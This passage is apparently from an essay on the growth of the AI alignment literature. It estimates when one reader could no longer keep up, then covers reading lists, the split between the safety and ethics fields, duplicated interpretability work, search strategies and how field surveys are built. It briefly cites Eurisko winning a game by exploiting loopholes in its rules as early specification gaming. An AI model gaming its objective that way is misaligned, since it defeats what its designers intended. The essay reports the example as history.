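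For the quick full-time reader, then, the choice of definition moves the date from 2020 to some time after 2026. Assumptions about reading speed have less effect than one might expect, because the literature grows so fast. If the number of items grows by a factor of g each year, a reader who can cover k times as many items falls behind log k ÷ log g years later. With g at 2.1, as in the conference counts, the results are as follows:

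- Doubling the reading hours postpones the date by about 11 months.
- Reading full-time instead of one day a week postpones it by just over two years.
- Spending twenty minutes on each item instead of three hours postpones it by three years.

Assuming that a careful reader needs only an hour and a half per paper would therefore move the date by less than a year.

The same formula can account for quality. If most safety papers are not substantive, as the trader behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* believed, perhaps only a quarter of Silva's papers deserve a careful reading. That would be about 320 papers in 2025, well within the full-time reader's limit, but at the recent rate of growth the number would pass 600 in 2026. A strict standard would therefore delay the date by one or two years.

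But the reader first has to find the good quarter. Reading each of the 1,282 papers for twenty minutes would take 427 hours, more than the one-day-a-week reader has in a year. Even finding the safety papers takes time. The three largest conferences accepted 12,249 papers on all subjects in 2025, and looking at each title for ten seconds would take 34 hours.

### The backlog

These limits apply to someone who has kept up so far. A newcomer also has to read earlier years' work, which was manageable for some time. Riedel and Deibel's database had about 930 items when they released it, including some older work and the more notable blog posts. Reading all of them quickly would take 310 hours, or less than a year at one day a week. Reading them carefully would take a full-time reader about a year and a half.

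By 2022 the backlog was much larger. The collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled that year contains 53.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, it would take 3,570 hours to read, which is two years full-time or ten years at one day a week.

This figure is a poor measure of the alignment literature. The collection includes more than 28,000 LessWrong posts on every subject, along with 23 books, hundreds of transcripts and 278 posts from the blog Qualia Computing. On the other hand, 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and few people could follow a mathematical argument that fast.

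A better estimate uses only the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and the 707 arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues collected by hand. Reading these quickly would take about 950 hours, or half a year full-time, while reading them carefully would take more than 8,500 hours, or nearly five years. Carefully reading the nearly 4,000 papers in the database built with Claude would take more than six years full-time, or 33 years at one day a week. A newcomer can no longer catch up by careful reading, because more papers come out each year than a full-time reader can finish in that time.

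### What the readers themselves reported

In April 2019 Shah, who was trying to follow the whole field, reported that the amount of writing worth covering had grown considerably over the previous year, especially since the launch of the Alignment Forum. Shah expected the growth to continue and predicted, "I won't be able to keep up." Shah considered paying others to write summaries or accepting them from volunteers, but thought it better to summarise a smaller share of the work.

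Larks's annual reviews covered more organisations than the newsletter did. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* calls summarising a whole year's output a heroic undertaking, but credits Larks with evaluating only "a large fraction" of that year's research. Shah saw Larks's 2020 review as a stark demonstration of how much work the newsletter left out.

In April 2021, shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary, Shah acknowledged covering fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, although there was more alignment research to cover, and warned that the newsletter had become a worse source for an overview of the field. Shah attributed the change to selecting articles partly by how well they fitted firmer views about which work mattered, and to explaining each one at greater length, rather than to a lack of time. Shah thought other researchers would have picked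 quite a different set.

Larks published the last of the annual reviews in December 2021. It aimed to give donors who had paid no attention all year nearly everything they needed, but Larks admitted cutting corners because of a job and other commitments. With more material and less time each year, Larks was spending more time collecting scattered information and less analysing it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's researchers and associated academics published so much that Larks discussed only a sample of their papers. Larks also generally did not check proofs.

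Two years later, Gavin and others published the 2023 Shallow Review, a long index of active work in technical AI safety. They wrote, "No one has read all of this material, including us." The index included any line of work that Gavin knew about and that someone had recently worked on. Gavin thought the list was probably a couple of months behind and still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. It left out secret work, and Gavin had not looked for research by academics who did not call their work alignment.

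These reports fit the arithmetic for careful reading fairly well. In 2019, reading Riedel and Deibel's 92 technical papers at three hours each would have taken 276 hours. Reading as many as 580 forum posts at an hour each would have brought the total to about 860 hours, somewhat more than Shah was spending on the newsletter. Larks reported difficulties in 2021, when even someone reading papers and posts carefully full-time could have fallen behind.

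For quick reading, however, the reports come earlier than the arithmetic suggests. In 2023 Silva counted 160 conference papers. With 580 forum posts, that makes 740 items, which a quick reader could have covered in about 250 hours, or less than a day a week. There were also preprints, company reports and earlier work to read, but these figures give no reason to think a full-time reader couldn't have kept up by reading quickly. Although Gavin's statement is good evidence that nobody had read everything, it is weak evidence that doing so was impossible. Most researchers have other work to do, and few would want to spend a day a week on papers unrelated to their own.

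### Whether anyone ever read everything

A sceptic could object that nobody ever kept up, so there was no date when people stopped. The agent foundations work that Shah skipped was a large omission. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the literature into five groups, and the largest was alignment foundations, which they identified as the field's historical origin. It probably made up an even greater share of the field in 2018, when the newsletter began, than it did later.

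The databases had gaps too, some of them deliberate. Riedel thought including every relevant paper in the database would make the workload unmanageable. If so, the argument that the field was once small enough to read is partly circular, since the people counting the literature in 2020 had chosen a definition that kept it manageable.

Readers who relied on the forums may have missed even more. *You should go to ML conferences* offers a personal guess that conferences have two to three times as much relevant work on prosaic safety (the safety of systems built with current methods) as people find through the community's usual sources. The guess dates from a time when safety was already a mainstream subject at conferences, so it is weak evidence about 2018. Still, it supports Steinhardt's complaint that the community's lists missed good academic work.

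Some research, including the private Google Docs, was not available to read at all. Riedel and Deibel noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute no longer published its research by default. Its only entries for 2020, apart from some blog posts, were papers that had first come out as preprints several years earlier. Kirchner and colleagues also mention instant messages and manuscripts that authors shared only semi-publicly.

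The sceptic is right that nobody read everything, but the reasons for the gaps have changed. Shah skipped agent foundations because it was difficult, and more reading time alone would not have solved this. At ten hours an item, which is plausible for unfamiliar mathematics, a full-time reader could cover only 180 items a year. For other public research, the gaps were small enough to fill. Someone who distrusted Shah's selection in 2019 could have read all 92 technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database in seven weeks of full-time work. Reading all of Silva's papers for 2025 would take about two years of full-time work.

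Riedel's definition does not explain this change, because Silva used one fixed definition for every year and still found nearly 38 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Researchers could no longer check for themselves what a summary or a list had left out.

### A range of dates

The table gives the year each reader fell behind, depending on what they wanted to cover. The column that includes the Alignment Forum is the least certain, because it relies on the upper limit of 580 posts a year.

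| Reader | Three largest conferences | Silva's ten conferences | Ten conferences and the Alignment Forum | ETO's broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, one day a week | 2024 | By 2023 | About 2019 | 2018 or earlier |
| Careful, full-time | 2025 | 2025 | 2020 to 2024 | 2018 or earlier |
| Quick, one day a week | 2026 | 2025 | 2024 or 2025 | 2018 or earlier |
| Quick, full-time | Not yet | Not by 2025 | Not by 2025 | About 2020 |

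The common claim that one person could follow the field until about 2019 is right for a working researcher who wanted to read papers and forum posts carefully. Staying aware of the full literature requires only quick reading, and a researcher with one day a week could probably have done that until 2024 or 2025, or somewhat longer by skipping the less substantial papers. A full-time reader could still do it for conference papers in 2025, but hardly anyone reads full-time.

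If someone says in 2026 that they keep up with the whole field in a day a week, it is useful to ask what they leave out. At that pace, they would have had 17 minutes for each of Silva's papers for 2025, and no time for forum posts, preprints or anything the AI companies published on their own sites.

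## Choosing what to read and finding out what has already been done

Anyone who can't read everything has to decide what to skip, usually without knowing what is in it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database that a former trader built partly because there "wasn't a clear way to find relevant papers" for practical projects. The problem is older than the field's recent growth. When Shah was still writing the Alignment Newsletter, one person who wanted to follow the field could keep track of organisations by subscribing to their newsletters, checking their websites and asking them at the end of the year what was missing, but had no method for academic work and thought arXiv looked like "a morass".

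### How researchers choose

The simplest rule is to read within one's own subfield. Gavin advised most readers of the 2023 Shallow Review to read the opening commentary and skim only the section on their own area. A researcher who does this will notice direct competitors and follow-up work, but may miss a useful method from another subfield or the same idea under another name.

Many researchers also follow particular authors or laboratories, which is a good way to hear about new directions early. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, Anthropic's work often becomes the community's focus, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain in *Mechanistic?*. In 2023, Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and many papers followed. Someone who followed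 only Anthropic might not have learned that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had been working on sparse encodings since at least 2018.

Votes and social media help readers find work that others found interesting, including work by unknown authors. But only people who use a site can vote there, so a conference paper that nobody links to gets no votes. Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that learns a reader's preferences and recommends preprints. Its recommendations improved as Shah gave it more data, while Twitter became less useful. Such a recommender saves time, but it learns from a reader's past choices, so it is unlikely to correct their blind spots.

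Colleagues can say which papers matter for a specific project and which published results nobody trusts. But they have often read the same things, and some advise against reading much. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, often heard people in the safety community tell junior colleagues to start projects rather than concentrate on the literature. He agreed that project experience was irreplaceable but thought this advice led to insularity.

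Annotated reading lists make an expert's choices available to people who don't know the expert. The best-known list for mechanistic interpretability is by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area. Nanda published *An extremely opinionated annotated list of my favourite mechanistic interpretability papers* in 2022 and replaced it with a much longer version in 2024. The second version groups papers by technique, puts the most important in bold, and explains which parts to study closely and which to skim. Nanda thought reading the notes might be about as useful as skimming the papers.

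Nanda acknowledges that the list favours recent work, includes many of Nanda's own papers, and does not always credit the first paper on an idea. When a reader of the first version asked why it classed a survey of methods for studying networks' internal structure as "the rest of interpretability", Nanda admitted to having "only vaguely skimmed" the survey. Experts also disagree about the papers on the list. One reader of the second version objected that its first paper, an Anthropic article on the mathematics of language models, made a false claim about very simple models. Nanda agreed the criticism was fair but kept the recommendation because the article teaches useful ways of thinking.

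Such lists also go out of date. Between the two versions, Nanda lost enthusiasm for tracing by hand how small models perform a single narrow task, an approach that had been popular in 2023. About a year and a half after the second version, Nanda wrote that it badly needed an update, though the original had taken only five to ten hours to write. The terminology changes as well. *The Story So Far*, a glossary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, began as its author's personal reminder of what all the techniques are.

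### From generalists to specialists

In 2019 Shah and Larks were still trying to follow the whole field. Four years later Gavin told people to stick to their own section, and reported that the active research agendas had changed completely in the previous five years. A generalist therefore has to keep replacing old knowledge as well as adding to it. Expertise seems to have become narrow, judging by Nanda's lists, which cover one part of interpretability, itself one part of technical safety.

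These examples suggest that researchers have specialised, but they don't show how far. Citations and co-authorship provide broader, though indirect, evidence.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares how often papers in five large subfields of AI cited each other between 2000 and 2024 with the rate expected by chance. Citations within each subfield became less common relative to chance. In the subfield labelled AI, they fell from twice the chance level to 0.4 times. Citations between subfields were mostly below chance, and only those from computer vision to machine learning clearly exceeded it. The decline in citations within subfields is evidence against a simple story of growing isolation, but the subfields are too large to show whether, say, interpretability researchers still read about agent foundations.

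The evidence for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics is much stronger. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

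The scores depend on difficult judgements. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second comparison is less independent. The count of papers that never mention the other field is easier to interpret, but many of these papers didn't need to mention it, since someone who defends chatbots against attacks may have nothing to learn from a study of bias in hiring.

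Both fields try to explain why a model gave a particular answer, find out what people value, and build tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who work in parallel without discussing their differences may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Of the shortest co-author chains connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers, 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the chains. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few authors having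 very many collaborators, which would be true without any divide between the fields.

Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what people read, because they read many authors they never work with. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The data show two separate groups of collaborators, but the evidence that alignment itself has split into groups that ignore each other is still mostly anecdotal.

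### When attention settles on famous papers

If readers choose papers that others already know, the best-known papers may get a growing share of attention. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected the effect to be strongest in years when a field published many papers, for two reasons. Overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so they are likely to pass over ideas that don't fit. And when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread through the whole field.

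The citations fit this prediction. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited papers gained a larger share as the field grew:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

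The list of most-cited papers also changed less in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. They estimated it at 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers received as many new citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

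It became harder for new papers to join the list, and those that succeeded rose faster. Among papers published in 1980, the typical successful paper took nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a field of 1,000, but less than a year in a field of 100,000. In the larger field, a paper that did not become famous quickly was therefore unlikely to be discovered later.

Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. They estimated that in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers are disruptive in this sense, compared with 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000.

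It is unclear how much of this applies to alignment. Silva's count of 1,282 papers for 2025 is near the small end of the range, where famous papers still lose their place fairly often, while ETO's count of more than 9,000 a year would be enough for a noticeable effect. The data also end in 2014 and come from a database of formal publications, so they don't cover forum posts. If the agendas changed completely in five years, as Gavin reported, alignment in 2023 had the opposite problem from a field where old ideas stay dominant.

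It is also uncertain whether a field's size causes its progress to slow. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether a new field might explore several directions, settle on a productive set of papers and then grow because of them. Field size still had a significant effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other explanations.

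One of their results does seem relevant to alignment researchers. Even established scholars cited the famous papers more often when their field was publishing a lot. An alignment researcher looking through a year's papers from the largest machine learning conferences faces the same overload, even if few of those papers are about alignment.

### How interpretability came to have two literatures

The best-documented case of researchers overlooking earlier work is in interpretability. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what language models learn, and in 2018 they founded BlackBoxNLP, a workshop on the subject that quickly became popular. Mechanistic interpretability started separately, with work on image classifiers. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a model's answer.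 In 2021 Olah and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the group's goals and methods there continued those of an existing field.

The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, researchers in the new one shared most of their work on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that its members may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

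When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, criticised one prominent paper for ignoring about five years of work on its subject. Popular introductions made such oversights more likely because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, they often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

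Casper made a similar charge from inside the safety community in 2023. The main example was research on single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah's group called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020 and attributed them to "superposition", in which a network spreads one feature across many neurons. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described in 2012 how networks mix different kinds of information across their neurons, which they called "entanglement", and a large literature had followed. Olah's group mentioned this literature without citing any of it, and said it tended to focus on a different type of model. Casper thought this difference did not matter much and that two groups were now studying the same problem under different names, but acknowledged that Olah's group discussed earlier work much more thoroughly in 2022.

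Several researchers agreed and added examples. One pointed out that causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for testing explanations of a neural network, closely resembled academic work on causal abstraction. Another thought that people on the Alignment Forum knew little about work on causality more recent than a 2008 textbook.

Others thought the charge of reinvention went too far. Casper, who posts as scasper, had argued that explaining a network amounts to writing a program that behaves like it, which computer scientists already study as program synthesis. From this, Casper concluded that results from tiny models would not carry over to large ones. One critic replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for this connection, and that simple problems have often led scientists to theories that help with difficult ones. Another argued that looking at an old problem in a new way is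 valuable in itself. Casper agreed that this can be productive but denied that it justified "redundant work in isolation".

Such disputes are hard to settle because two groups can work on the same question without duplicating each other's answers. In a related argument about finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to causality that came out of the alignment community, a critic pointed to hundreds of academics working on the same question. When asked where any of them had already produced the same theory, the critic conceded that they had not, but thought people who hadn't read the existing work were unlikely to improve on it.

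*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers made a similar defence, arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree in at least one case, although both had worked in the older tradition. NLP researchers had described the roles of individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. Anthropic's researchers went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

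Good evidence therefore supports the charge that safety researchers neglected earlier work, but it is only partly true that they merely repeated it. The communities have since moved closer together. NLP researchers now speak at mechanistic interpretability workshops, and many of them call their own research "mechanistic".

### How to search for earlier work

These cases suggest a procedure for finding out whether someone has already tried an idea:

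1. Describe the mechanism in ordinary words, without using its name.
2. Find out what academics and forum writers each call it, and search for all of the terms.
3. Take the closest match and follow its citations in both directions, to the works it cites and to later works that cite it.
4. Ask a specialist, preferably from the other community, whether the idea has another name.

The second step matters because the vocabularies differ so much:

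| Mechanism or aim | Common terms in alignment research | Other terms in academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | Polysemanticity, superposition | Entanglement, distributed coding |
| Copying internal activity from one run of a model into another | Activation patching, resample ablation | Causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention |
| Explaining why a model gave an answer | Interpretability | Explainability |

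The academic terms may not sound like alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the vocabulary of peer-reviewed safety research and finds one large group of papers about controlling agents safely under constraints and another about classification methods such as random forests. A survey can provide many of these terms at once, and AI search tools can suggest others.

Suppose a researcher in 2020 had noticed neurons that respond to unrelated things. Searching for "polysemantic neurons" would have turned up little. If the researcher had instead described the aim as separating kinds of information that a network has mixed together, that could have led to "disentangled representations", and from there to Bengio's 2012 paper and the many later papers that cite it. The article by Olah's group cited nothing from that literature, so following its references would have failed, but its passing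 mention of disentangling would have supplied the right search term. This is a generous test, because a good description is much easier to choose when one already knows the answer.

Activation patching is a second test. To find which part of a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, a researcher can run the model on a sentence about Jordan and a matching one about the baseball player Babe Ruth, then copy some of the internal activity from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "basketball", the copied part probably carried the information. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. A search for "activation patching" alone could easily miss them. Nanda's 2024 list gives four other names for the technique, along with a complaint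 that researchers can't agree on one.

Some relevant work predates all the modern terms. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko twice won a national championship in a role-playing game by exploiting loopholes in the rules. This is an early example of what alignment researchers now call specification gaming, but Lenat reported it in a paper about programs that learn new problem-solving rules. A reader is likely to find that paper only through the first step of the procedure.

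Following citations works poorly where the literatures don't cite each other. Most of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected never refer to AI ethics, so a reader can't find that work through their references. Academic papers also seldom cite forum posts. In such cases, asking a specialist may be the only practical way to find earlier work, and an email takes very little time compared with months spent on a project that someone has already completed.

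### Whether duplication matters

Gavin complained in 2023 that alignment had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that the field had no reliable way to retain what it had learned. People did not generally know what others were working on, which ideas had been abandoned or why, or which had only been renamed. Knowledge about failures is the most easily lost, because someone who gives up on an idea has little reason to write about it. The next person may then spend months discovering the same problem.

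Researchers can also adopt a method without learning about its known problems. A probe is a simple classifier used to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so they developed better comparisons and simpler probes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later took up probing and repeated the earlier arguments about whether it works. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these newer probes have many of the old weaknesses.

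But duplication can be useful, because a result that two teams reach separately is less likely to come from one team's mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want safety and ethics researchers to cooperate on shared problems, but they also see value in letting communities pursue independent lines of inquiry. Merging the communities could make everyone rely on the same assumptions.

Work that revisits an earlier result can reveal even more. One well-known paper claimed to edit facts inside a language model, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Later work showed that the method added a new fact strong enough to override the old one, instead of replacing it. As a result, if a prompt included a sentence praising the Eiffel Tower, the edited model might then output that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Nanda recommends reading such exchanges because they show how easily a researcher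 can believe an elegant but wrong explanation.

The people who found this flaw knew which paper they were checking. Accidental duplication provides the same kind of check only if someone notices that the two results are about the same thing, which is unlikely when each team uses its own terms. Teams could keep most of the benefit by working separately and citing each other afterwards.

### The case for skipping most papers

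Some researchers think they lose little by leaving most of the literature unread. Looking back on the 2024 list, Nanda said that surveying every paper is often unhelpful because "lots of papers are not worth reading". Nanda's standard for important work is very high, and probably fewer than half the papers on the list meet it. On this view, a newcomer learns more from studying a few papers closely, with an expert's comments, than from a complete bibliography.

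Others argue that the right amount of reading depends on a person's role. Someone who advises a government needs an accurate picture of what leading researchers believe and why. A researcher whose job is to produce new ideas for others to evaluate probably shouldn't start by building that picture. A participant in the same discussion replied that researchers do need to keep up, but more to learn what the problems are than to look for solutions.

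This view is persuasive for individual papers. Few people who study polysemantic neurons would need to read more than a handful of the papers on entanglement, and a good survey might be enough. But Casper was complaining about a whole literature that the safety community had largely ignored. Researchers have to know that a literature exists before they can decide to skip most of it, and they won't learn about earlier work from a reading list that starts in 2021.

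## Writing a survey of the whole field

People have surveyed AI safety in three main ways. Larks, working alone, judged organisations for donors. The Shallow Reviews, written by teams, mapped who was working on what. Academics searched bibliographic databases and sorted the results.

### One reader judging organisations

Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst, who looks at what a company achieves with its money. In annual reviews from 2016 to 2021, Larks set the research of each AI safety organisation against its budget. The last review covers December 2020 to November 2021, and Larks worked roughly as follows:

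1. Collect the year's papers, mostly from public sources, and email each organisation a few simple questions.
2. File each paper under its first author's organisation, give it a topic tag, and write a paragraph on the more relevant ones, often with an opinion.
3. Divide the organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned budget, to see how long the money would last.
4. Send each organisation the draft of its own section. At least 22 received one.
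5. Weigh the research against the resources and decide where to donate.

In the third step, Larks divided each organisation's reserves by its planned annual spending to estimate how long its money would last. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, had $2.4 million and planned to spend $2 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years. AI Safety Support, which coached newcomers to the field, had $440,000 and a planned budget of $650,000, so it had enough for about eight months. Larks treated these figures as a rough measure of urgency and gave less weight to appeals from organisations that wanted much more than 18 months' reserves.

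Larks had no formula for the last step and gave papers no scores, but the paragraphs often contained real criticism. For example, Larks summarised the researcher Andrew Critch's description of futures in which competition between AI companies ends in human extinction, then objected that strong competition usually benefits consumers and that companies under such pressure could not afford to fortify themselves against humanity. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Larks for also drawing conclusions about where the field was heading and where donors might give, which its author considered far harder than summarising.

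Judging organisations by past output favours established ones. Larks accepted this, arguing that new groups should get their money from people who know them well. Secret research was a harder problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had stopped publishing by default, released almost nothing in 2018. Refusing to fund such work would push researchers to reveal results that might be dangerous, but funding it on trust would also reward anyone who had produced nothing. Larks considered several solutions, such as having large donors read the secret work and vouch for it, but found none satisfactory.

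An organisation can also do good research without being a good place to donate. In 2021 Larks concluded that many of the organisations doing the best work were companies or already had enough money, and that others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them. Larks donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, which chooses individual researchers to support, and published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

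By then Larks also had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them individually. Readers had to assume that any organisation in the review might be affected. One reader suggested at least marking each conflict as mild or strong. Larks agreed that this would be more useful, but could not reveal even which groups the conflicts involved. This is a serious weakness in a review that depends on one person's judgement, because readers can't tell which opinions to discount.

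The 2021 review ended with a request for a research assistant to email organisations, look up information on their websites and enter it in a spreadsheet. Larks never published another, later explaining that the reviews had been "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" that helped an unknown number of people. They received many votes on the forum, but so did posts that had taken much less effort. Some donors said the reviews had helped them, sometimes years later and usually without saying how much. The highlight for Larks was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks heard about only long afterwards.

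Someone at Manifund, a charity that funds such projects, then offered to pay for the earlier reviews and to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023. If an offer like that had come while the reviews were still running, it might have helped with both the workload and the doubt about whether anyone used them.

### Teams mapping research agendas

After Larks stopped, surveys no longer included advice on which organisations deserved money. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, describes each team's target problem, approach and approximate size. Gavin's 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* instead groups the work by research agenda, a line of work shared by several papers and people. This made it easier to find everyone working on the same idea, whatever their organisation.

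A typical entry gives a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which explains how the work would make AI safer if it succeeded. It then lists some of the researchers, an estimate of how many people work on the agenda, and recent papers, critiques and funders. Gavin had wanted to cover only alignment, but this would have excluded most of what people were doing, including much of the work on testing models for dangerous abilities. The review therefore covers technical safety more broadly.

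Many entries in the 2023 review contain only a question mark. One covers each group's trustworthiness, including how well it keeps secrets and whether it is committed to the common good. Gavin deliberately left these unscored as a reminder of how little people in the field know about each other.

The next year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) updated the list, using only public information and about an hour of work per entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a larger project by the research firm Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, and it leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and anything that was not public.

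The team began by collecting links from many sources:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts about AI
- four people's published lists of links
- a year of Twitter posts, followed less systematically, and the pages of several conferences and workshops

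A language model then removed links that seemed irrelevant and sorted the rest into provisional categories. It missed things systematically, so the team loosened the filter, checked everything that passed, and reclassified the papers by hand. Team members divided the agendas among themselves and spent about two hours on each entry. Ten friends in the field read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

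*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, gives two sets of figures for how much the team kept, and they do not quite agree. It reports that the team kept about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in its original collection, which means it rejected roughly two-thirds. It also mentions 3,300 candidates and about 800 links in the finished review, which would put the share rejected at about three-quarters.

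The finished review has 74 entries on research agendas, as well as separate entries on AI companies. Together the 74 list about 770 papers and posts, counting repeats. At two hours an entry, the team spent 148 hours on them, or between 11 and 12 minutes per item. That is little more than half of a quick reader's twenty minutes, and it had to include writing the entry. The average also hides large differences:

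| Entry | Papers and posts listed | Minutes for each, at two hours an entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Various redteams (attacks on current models to find their faults) | 57 | 2 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 3 |
| Capability evals | 34 | 3.5 |
| Debate | 6 | 20 |
| The "Neglected Approaches" Approach | 3 | 40 |
| LLM introspection training | 2 | 60 |

The actual time spent on each entry must have varied, and team members had already read some of the papers. But nobody can read 57 papers in two hours, so the entries on the busiest agendas must be based on titles, abstracts and what their writers already knew.

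The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. These counts are a poor measure of how fast the field is growing. The team estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360. Even if the literature had doubled, as the number of safety papers at the largest conferences did, the review would have had about 600 links. The team acknowledged that it had also searched harder for work to include.

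The team expects that such a detailed list will eventually be too much work to compile by hand, even with help from language models. In reply to a comment, it said it was thinking of updating the review in real time instead of once a year. A 2026 edition on the annual schedule would cover the year to 30 November 2026, so it would probably not be due by early December.

### Academic and official reviews

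Academic reviewers try to make the selection repeatable by writing down the search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also studied the divide between safety and ethics, searched two bibliographic databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to match each of three groups of terms:

- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence" or "reinforcement learning"
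- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete"

The search returned 2,666 different papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations, partly to catch important preprints. They read the titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the papers that remained. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, did not express a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, 14% of the total.

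The review concluded that AI safety is a broad field that extends older kinds of safety engineering, and that people should not equate it with preventing existential catastrophe. The review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed work fits this description, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because its search favoured that conclusion. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a model that copes well with messy data, and the largest group of papers in the review is about noise and outliers. The smallest group is about undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down).

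Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and most preprints, where researchers discuss corrigibility much more. They acknowledged that a comprehensive review would have to include the forums. Their search terms and exclusions are at least public, so a critic can change them and see whether the result changes. It would be much harder to test Larks's sense of which papers were relevant in this way.

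The search was also old by the time the review came out in 2025, since it had ended on 1 November 2023. arXiv's rule on survey articles now makes it harder to shorten such delays with an early preprint.

*Methodology* lists 18 other attempts to map the field or part of it, so someone looking for an overview now has to choose among several. They include the International AI Safety Report, an official review for governments, whose 2025 edition already had two updates when the Shallow Review came out. Others are academic surveys, lists of organisations and requests for research proposals.

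The three designs also differ in who checks the survey. Larks showed drafts to the organisations under review, which knew the facts but had an interest in the verdict. The Shallow Review team asked friends and specialists, then invited corrections from anyone. An academic review goes to a few peer reviewers, who can assess the method but are unlikely to open hundreds of papers. In each case, the people whose work the survey describes are the most motivated to check it, but they usually see only the part about their own work.

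### Invented titles and missing work

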